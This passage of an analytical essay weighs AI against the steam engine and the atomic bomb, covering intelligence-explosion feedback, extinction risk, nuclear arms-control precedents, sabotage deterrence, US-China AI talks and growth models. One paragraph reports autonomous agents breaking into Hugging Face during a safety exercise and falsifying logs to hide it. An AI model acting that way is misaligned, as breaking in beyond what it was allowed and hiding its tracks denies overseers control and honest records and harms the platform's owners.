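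In terms of the chain reaction, 9% a point gives a *k* of about 0.6 (9 ÷ 15). A 1% improvement would lead to another of 0.6%, then one of 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. So feedback too weak to sustain itself can still make progress considerably faster.

Even 0.6 is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from engineers rating their own productivity and labour is only one of the things research needs. In a METR survey, technical workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would be about 4% a point, which gives a *k* of about 0.3. The engineers were also rating Claude Mythos Preview, while the calculation used a different model's score. The inputs are too rough to rule out a *k* above 1, but given this estimate, the burden of proof is on anyone who says the explosion has already begun.

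It also averages over a period when feedback was getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. If researchers get more from each new model than they did from the last, the loop could become self-sustaining even though it wasn't before.

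The loop may also weaken. Researchers have to train experimental models to find out whether an idea works, so a thousand automated researchers could be left waiting for the same computers. AI may also run out of improvements in the areas where it helps most. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computation. If AI eliminated the computation needed for one of them, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind.

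An acceleration could also be limited to some fields. AI might improve quickly at mathematics and programming but slowly at other work, because medicine and many other fields depend on slow trials. A chain reaction in uranium isn't uneven in this way, because every split nucleus adds to the same explosion.

### A danger to everyone

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers. The signatories were comparing how much attention these dangers deserve. The statement did not explain how AI might kill everyone or give evidence that it could.

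Physicists could use calculation to judge one of the worst dangers of the atomic bomb. During the war, some worried that an explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They worked out how much energy nuclear reactions in the air could release and how quickly it would escape, and concluded that such a fire would go out. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, because no theory connects a model's abilities with the number of people it could kill. Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction is a judgement, and other experts who know the same facts give very different figures.

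Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply to such warnings that harm from AI depends on how people use it and what defences they have. They give the example of a fraudulent email that asks for a password. A model that writes a persuasive message has no information about whether a salesman or a thief will send it, so they would rather rely on email filters and secure logins, which stop the thief whoever wrote the message. A city has no comparable defence once an atomic bomb has exploded above it.

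The business scholar Amar Bhidé thinks the nuclear analogy is altogether misleading. He argues that technologies normally develop in many small steps, as developers and users discover what works by trial and error. The atomic bomb was an exception, because a secret government programme built it for a single purpose. AI already has many developers and a huge number of users, so he considers it an ordinary technology whose faults people should be able to correct as they find them.

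Bhidé's argument works well against predictions of a sudden jump, but less well against predictions of a catastrophe. People can learn from their mistakes only if they survive them. A technology that improved in small steps could still help someone design a disease, which might spread around the world before anyone developed a vaccine. Email filters can respond to a new fraud within hours, but public health systems can't respond that quickly to a new disease.

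A break-in in July 2026 also shows the limits of focusing on how customers use AI. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models got into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Rules for customers would not have prevented this, because it happened in a test. An atomic bomb can't pick its own target, so in this respect AI is a new kind of danger. The break-in is evidence that AI can escape control, but it was far less destructive than the bombing of a city and does not yet show that AI could kill everyone.

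### The Manhattan Project as a model

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, has become a model for American AI policy. In November 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a similar programme to develop artificial general intelligence. A year later President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order requires the Department of Energy to link the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and use them to train AI models for research in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials.

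The Genesis Mission resembles the Manhattan Project mainly in its sense of urgency. The Manhattan Project made one product for one customer and kept it secret until Hiroshima. The Genesis Mission is supposed to speed up many kinds of science, and it relies partly on private companies, which also build the leading AI models and sell them to the public. The closest material similarity is in how the money is spent. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's cost went to factories and to producing material that could sustain a chain reaction, and AI companies likewise spend huge sums on data centres and chips.

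The project's history also shows that a race can continue after the rival has dropped out. Scientists joined it because they feared Germany would get the bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

American leaders still talk about AI as a race. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes a CBS report in which Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. The United States won the race for the atomic bomb, but its monopoly lasted only until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. Trump would be right only if the winner in AI could keep its lead or use it to stop others from catching up.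 A strong version of Good's feedback loop might make that possible, since the leader would pull further ahead each year, but a weak version would not.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, including uranium mining, and inspect all countries. No country could veto the punishment of one that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

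The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons first, and only then set up a system of control. Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk. If the Americans disarmed first, the Soviet Union could build a bomb in secret. If inspections came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory while only the Americans had the bomb. In December 1946 a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but nobody could carry it out without Soviet agreement.

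The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied the plan in 2021 for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They found that a radical scheme for international control can win wide support, but that secrecy and distrust can easily undermine that support. AI would raise the same problem of who goes first. A country that opened its laboratories to inspectors would reveal its methods, and one that paused its research would have to trust that the others had paused too.

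Countries still achieved partial control of nuclear weapons without the world authority that Baruch had proposed. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

### What can inspectors count?

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because they can weigh the material they look for. The agency's rule of thumb is that a country might be able to make a bomb with 8 kilograms of plutonium, or with highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Producing either requires large, expensive plants. The table compares this fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, with three things that AI developers need. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

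| | Can inspectors count it? | Can people copy it? | How it could escape control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, by weight | No | Theft or a secret plant |
| AI chips | Yes, though there are millions | Only with advanced factories | Smuggling, or renting computers abroad |
| Training software | No | Yes, almost for free | Leaks, publication or staff changing jobs |
| Model weights | Not reliably, once they have been copied | Yes, almost for free | Theft or public release |

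Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, and the United States already restricts their sale to China. But someone can use a chip without possessing it, whereas a bomb maker must possess the plutonium. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on data centres in other countries where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Export controls may also encourage a rival to develop its own supply. Global Times reports that Trump acknowledged China would make its own chips if the United States refused to sell them.

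A limit on chips also becomes less effective as software improves. If algorithms need only a third as much computation each year as the year before, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years (100,000 ÷ 3³). The true figure might be much higher, because some improvements help mainly with very large training runs. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that algorithms at small scale become only 1.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the model would still need about 30,000 chips. Either way, inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit. Nuclear engineers also learned to build bombs with less material, but far more slowly.

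Chips can therefore help control who trains the next powerful model, but they are much less useful for controlling a model that already exists. If someone steals the weights, the original owner still has them and may not notice.

### Deterrence by sabotage

After the Baruch Plan failed, the superpowers came to rely on deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, neither could launch a nuclear attack without expecting to be destroyed in return. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect something similar with AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer. They call their version "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state came close to building an AI system that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. Each state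 would know this and so would avoid starting such a project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are recommending attacks. They compare themselves to the Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. They also think states already have the means and the motive for sabotage, so the choice is whether to make the resulting stand-off stable.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation against a state that uses its weapons, and a nuclear attack is hard to miss. Sabotage must stop a rival before it finishes its AI system, so governments would have to judge how close the rival was from signs such as the size of a data centre. They could mistakenly attack an ordinary commercial project, or miss a dangerous one that needed fewer chips because it had become more efficient.

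*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as more promising than an all-out race but raises several objections. Sabotage could escalate into war, and it would probably slow AI development without stopping it. Both sides would also have to accept the delay. If states protected their projects so well that cyberattacks no longer worked, the only remaining threat would be to fire missiles at data centres, which would be far more dangerous.

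The history of nuclear sabotage supports the objection that sabotage only causes delay. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them and continued. A few years' delay could still help if governments used it to make AI safer or to negotiate, so the objection weakens the case for relying on sabotage alone.

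### The talks between the United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 before the end of November. After their meeting in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents and to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, which they planned for November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that later discussions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

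The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they had agreed not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. Xi had already agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement, as Bessent described it, covers much more. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

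None of this limits how powerful either country's AI can become. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions would not affect the competition between them, The Straits Times reports. He spoke only four days after the new chip restrictions. The promise would also be hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but may have no way to tell from outside whether a person really made a decision or just approved what a computer recommended.

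The closest nuclear precedent is therefore the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, rather than the Baruch Plan. The hotline gave the two leaders a quick way to clear up misunderstandings, though it removed no warheads. A similar channel for AI could help if, for example, an agent escaped control in one country and shut down a hospital in the other, and the victims mistook this for a deliberate attack.

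Unlike the nuclear hotline, an AI hotline would depend on reports from private companies, because they run most advanced AI systems. Governments controlled their own nuclear weapons and could expect to learn quickly if one went missing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

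## Is AI more consequential than every earlier invention?

One case for ranking AI above both the steam engine and the atomic bomb is that it could be the last invention people need to make. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued for this in four steps:

1. People can build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
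2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

To rank AI against earlier inventions, one also has to assume that an invention that makes all later ones is more important than any of them.

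### How well does each step hold up?

Vernor Vinge's *The coming technological singularity* quotes Good's prediction that someone would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century. Good was wrong about the date, but that doesn't make the machine impossible. His definition is a bigger problem because it covers every intellectual activity. The models of 2026 don't meet it, since they can help with advanced mathematics but still fail to count the faces in a picture.

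An intelligence explosion may not require a machine that surpasses people at everything, since one that surpassed them only at AI research could still design a better machine. But if it were no good at chemistry or engineering, people would still have to invent things in those fields. Lowering the requirement makes the explosion more likely, but the machine would no longer be the last invention people need to make.

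Inventing is also only partly intellectual. James Watt thought of his separate condenser in 1765, but he could not get an accurate enough cylinder for a large engine until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a new boring machine in 1774. Designing that machine was intellectual work too, as Good could reply, but someone still had to cast the iron, bore it and find out whether the engine leaked. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on research in any field depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks slow the research.

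One better machine also doesn't guarantee an explosion, since the feedback has to be strong enough to sustain itself, as in a chain reaction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that models have to keep becoming both more capable and more efficient, so that the same computers can run more automated researchers. If doubling the total research done to date less than doubles either capability or efficiency, each round of progress makes possible less research than the next round requires. Good wrote about better machines, but his explosion may also depend on having more of them.

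People often leave out Good's condition that the machine must be docile. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* cuts it from the end of his famous sentence. An ultraintelligent machine that nobody could control might still be the most consequential invention in history, but its consequences could be terrible. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

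If AI gets credit for everything it goes on to invent, then the transistor, electricity and writing should get credit for AI and all of AI's inventions too. By this rule, no invention could outrank one it depended on. It makes more sense to ask how much each invention changed people's lives, or how much it sped up later change.

### What would count as transformative?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, quote Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, calling AI "more profound than fire or electricity". To make such claims clearer, they ask how many areas of life a technology changes and how extreme the changes are. They count a change as transformative only if no group could reverse it in practice. For example, nobody could abolish electricity now without causing many deaths. They distinguish three levels.

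| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Most parts of life, with a radical change in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

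On this scale, AI could outrank the atomic bomb without being more destructive if it changed more areas of life. Whether it could outrank the steam engine is harder to assess because historians disagree about how much of the Industrial Revolution to credit to steam. Crafts, for example, estimates that steam contributed little early on.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no technology that clearly reached the top level alone. If AI did, it would be the first. But they point out that AI is arguably a method that leads to many technologies, such as machine translation and robots that learn. Comparing all of these with one kind of engine favours AI. It might be fairer to compare AI with powered machinery as a whole.

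The economist Perez (2024) goes further and treats AI as part of a larger revolution already under way. She compares AI to plastics, which spread through every industry from textiles to construction and replaced many human skills, but were not a technological revolution by themselves.

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, makes a more careful claim than Good. He thinks AI is starting to become a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics very gradually. If AI eventually replaced human labour in most fields, he would expect an unusually profound change, most comparable to the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming.

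Garfinkel's version requires machines only to work as well as ordinary employees and cost less, not to surpass the cleverest person. It also doesn't require an explosion or put AI above every earlier invention. However, it does require AI to take over most physical work as well as office work, which is far more than AI has done so far.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson used the history of growth to estimate how large the next such change might be. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he combined estimates of the world's total output over the past two million years. In his preferred model, history has three periods, or "growth modes", each with its own doubling time.

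| Growth mode | Time for world output to double | How many times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |

Suppose another mode follows, and the increase in speed is as large as one of these. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, so the new doubling time would be

329 ÷ 246 = 1.3 weeks, or

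329 ÷ 144 = 2.3 weeks.

If the economy doubled every 2.3 weeks, it would double almost 23 times in a year and become nearly seven million times as large. Hanson called such suggestions "fantastic", but pointed out that a forecast of industrial growth would have seemed just as fantastic to farmers before industrialization.

The two increases in speed are similar, but two cases can't show how much a third might differ. Hanson adds a third increase by treating the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 weeks, but brain size isn't economic output. If the pattern were a law, it should also apply again, and one more speed-up by a factor of 144 would make the economy double every 2.7 hours.

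The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of model. When Hanson simply added four growth curves together, the next doubling time ranged from less than three weeks to four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years. In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson (2000) says only that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

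Another weakness is that nobody has ever seen the world economy double in 6.3 years. Hanson's model treats that as the speed industry will reach once a long transition is over. But according to Open Philanthropy, world output in 2019 was twice what it had been in 2000, so the latest doubling took 19 years. If industry's doubling time is really 19 years, it is only 48 times as fast as farming, and another speed-up of that size would give

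19 ÷ 48 = 0.4 years,

or about five months. That would still be extraordinary, but it is nine times as long as 2.3 weeks.

Hanson checked his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and predicting the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold. The sum of four curves predicted 35-fold growth, but his preferred model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the transition to industry 40 years too late. The preferred model's dates for the next transition are also unreliable, since two of them, 1976 and 1996, had already passed.

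Some researchers think growth accelerated continuously instead of in separate modes. Suppose output takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5 and so on. These times add up to 40 years, so output would become infinite within 40 years. Mathematicians call this point a singularity. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues that Hanson cites, fitted a similar curve to world population. The curve reached infinity on the date in the title, which has now passed without the predicted singularity.

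Economic growth accelerated for a long time, then slowed. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double. The doubling that ended in AD 1000 took 1,000 years and the one that ended in 1975 took 15, but the next took 20. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the past half-century has been far behind the long-run trend.

The figures for ancient times are mostly informed guesses, so they can't settle the dispute. In a discussion of Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one commenter who had built a detailed statistical model of this history admitted that the data may be too poor for such models to add much to ordinary debate. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls Hanson's extrapolation only a best guess, since the growth modes may not follow any pattern.

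Both accounts show that growth was far slower for most of history, so today's rate isn't fixed. Industrial growth was itself unprecedented, so a lack of precedent isn't enough reason to reject a forecast of much faster growth. But neither account says that AI would cause the next change. Hanson thought computers might, because hardware was already doubling in power every year or two, but his growth figures can't confirm this.

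### When one task becomes almost free

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the best-known objection to forecasts of explosive growth. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their argument, AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and cause a singularity, but the sectors that are hardest to improve would keep limiting growth. This happens when tasks are complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for too little of another.

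Suppose a town has 100 workers and produces only houses. Every house needs a set of plans and a builder. In a year, a worker can either draw plans for two houses or build two houses. With 50 workers on each task, the town builds 100 houses a year.

Now an AI system makes drawing plans 1,000 times faster. Almost everyone can switch to building. With the equivalent of 99.9 workers building and 0.1 drawing plans, the town gets 199.8 houses. One of the two tasks now takes almost no labor, but output has only about doubled. Making the plans a million times faster instead would add less than one house.

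When tasks are strict complements, as they are here, and AI makes a share *s* of all the work free, output can rise by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

The limit is 2 when *s* is 50%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. Perfecting a task that makes up 2% of the work would raise output by about 2%. The limit is less strict when people can partly substitute one thing for another, as they often can. For example, cheap plans would do far more for the town if they could replace homes.

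This is why Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". He also warns that weak links could make AI's dangers arrive sooner than its benefits, because an economy needs all its links to work and an attacker has to break only one. Someone could use an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system long before AI can build houses.

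The objection is weaker if machines can eventually do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers whether physical tasks could remain bottlenecks permanently. When computing power is limited, they could remain bottlenecks if automating them takes a very large amount of it. If computing power keeps growing without limit, people keep their role only if automating some essential task would take an infinite amount. That is a strong assumption about any job that human bodies already do, though needing a very large amount of computing power could still delay automation for a long time.

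The bottleneck can also move quickly. Suppose AI takes over half the work still left to people in the town every year. The automated share rises from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, and the limit on output rises from 2 to 4 to 8 times the original. Output could then double every year even though there is always a bottleneck. The speed at which machines take over the remaining tasks matters most.

### The economic models of 2025 and 2026

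Economists have recently built several models of this process. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl say the profession is far from agreeing on how AI will affect growth.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford University are among the more cautious. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they studied growth in the main sectors of the American economy and found that machines' productivity at individual tasks had risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine that starts out level with a worker is twice as productive after about 23 years, so the economy benefits from handing tasks to machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti attribute about half of past growth to automation.

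They then used their model to simulate the future. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they suggest that AI might make output 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes their fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, a rate that doubles output in less than six years. Quoting only one of these figures misrepresents the model's results. Bayesian Investor himself expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

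Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a more dramatic result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They accept that new ideas get harder to find, but include two kinds of feedback that could make up for it: better technology in one field helps researchers in others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. When they fully automate software research and 5% of the work in other sectors in a simple simulation, output reaches a singularity within six years. In practice, growth would accelerate until it reached some limit the model leaves out, such as land or energy.

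Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough, so the two groups don't simply disagree about whether bottlenecks exist. The six years in their result begin only once software research is completely automated, which nobody has achieved. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls the conditions for explosive growth in Davidson's work "demanding".

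Good may also have overemphasized invention. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which AI can do essentially all work. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, because machines could build more machines without waiting for more workers. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough alone. If they are right, robot factories that could build more robot factories would be closer to a new industrial revolution than a brilliant program that could only design them.

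*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a similar combination of effects. A growing economy produces more data, which lets machines take over more tasks and makes it worth investing in more machines. Even if tasks are complements at any given moment, the data and the investment together can produce runaway growth, though neither can alone.

All these results depend on assumptions that economists can't yet check, such as how well people can substitute one task for another in an economy run mostly by machines. The models are more useful for identifying what would have to happen than for predicting when it will happen.

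### If one person's reasoning achieves little

Someone who believes that people reason poorly has less cause to be impressed by a machine that reasons as well as a person. They also have to explain what besides individual reasoning produced the steam engine and the atomic bomb.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks humans owe their success mostly to culture, which lets people accumulate useful knowledge that no individual could work out. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare a plant called nardoo so that it was safe to live on. The explorers ate it too, but without all the steps of the traditional method, and probably poisoned themselves slowly. They weren't stupid, but they had relied on their own judgement instead of knowledge built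 up over generations of trial and error.

A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues supports Henrich's view. They gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

François Chollet used a similar idea against Good in a 2017 essay. He argued that most human intelligence is stored outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions. No individual has ever designed a mind better than their own, so he saw no reason to expect that one slightly superhuman machine could. He also pointed out that science has many more researchers and better tools than it used to, yet the rate of important discoveries does not seem to be rising.

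Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about superhuman AI, replied that better brains can make an enormous difference. Chimpanzees live on the same planet as we do, he argued, but have built no civilisation because their brains are different. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go within days without studying human games and surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries.

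The comparison with chimpanzees shows that brains matter, but Herrmann's results suggest that ours matter largely because they let us learn from each other. AlphaGo Zero is a better answer to Chollet, since it learned without human culture. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games and score each one immediately, whereas an inventor usually has to build an engine to find out whether it will leak.

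Yudkowsky's supporters can also reply that AI doesn't have to rebuild culture from nothing, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of writing before anyone uses it. GPT-5 drew on this inherited knowledge when it found forgotten solutions to some of Erdős's problems. But a model can't inherit knowledge that nobody has written down. A model could have given Burke and Wills the Yandruwandha's recipe if the Yandruwandha had recorded it, but could not have learned it from the expedition's own notes.

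AI systems can also form something like a society, because a company that has trained one model can run many copies of it, whereas a human scientist takes about 25 years to raise and educate. Good (1962) suggested that machines could communicate so well that they would act as a single machine, while human committees rely on slow speech. Cold Takes describes long-run growth as a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. This loop has weakened because richer people no longer have more children, but copies of AI models could restore it.

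A million copies wouldn't necessarily make a million times as much progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work into useful parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Two teams can test two drugs at once, but neither can improve on a drug before knowing what was wrong with it. The author finds it implausible that researchers can always work in parallel, but still thinks that automating research would probably cause a technological explosion.

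Copies of a model may also all make the same mistake, so they may lack the disagreements that help groups of people solve Wason's card puzzle. Two copies of Gemini did worse than one on the Tower of Hanoi.

Someone with a low opinion of human reasoning can therefore more easily believe that machines will overtake people, but has less reason to think that overtaking one person would change the world. If they still believe AI will change the world, they have to base its importance on the number of copies, their speed and how well they share knowledge. Good's argument instead begins with a machine cleverer than any person.

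### Electricity and nuclear power

People have made sweeping claims for earlier technologies too. The American historian Henry Adams wrote that he began to see the huge dynamos at the Paris exhibition of 1900 as a moral force, much as early Christians saw the Cross. In 1920 Lenin defined communism as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country. In 1909 the chemist Frederick Soddy imagined that people who could release the energy in atoms might thaw the frozen poles and turn the world into a Garden of Eden. Lewis Strauss, who led the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1954 that the next generation could expect electricity "too cheap to meter".

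The claims for electricity were partly right. It changed almost every part of life, but factories took decades to benefit, and it did not bring about communism. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions like the light bulb, whose effect on productivity growth fades once everyone has one, from general-purpose technologies, which raise growth for longer. Someone who judged electricity only by the light bulb would therefore have underestimated its effect on growth.

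The claims for nuclear power were mostly wrong. Reactors now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, and customers still have meters.

We can't estimate how often such claims come true from a few famous examples, and nobody has a complete list. The examples do show that confident statements by well-informed people are weak evidence. But they aren't evidence that AI will disappoint, because Good's argument depends on a machine that can design a better machine, which neither a dynamo nor a reactor could do.

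Strauss's mistake is more useful as a warning about bottlenecks. Uranium fuel did turn out to be cheap, but reactors are expensive to build, and electricity companies also pay for power lines and staff. If AI makes reasoning almost free, laboratories, clinical trials and construction will still be expensive unless machines make them cheaper too.
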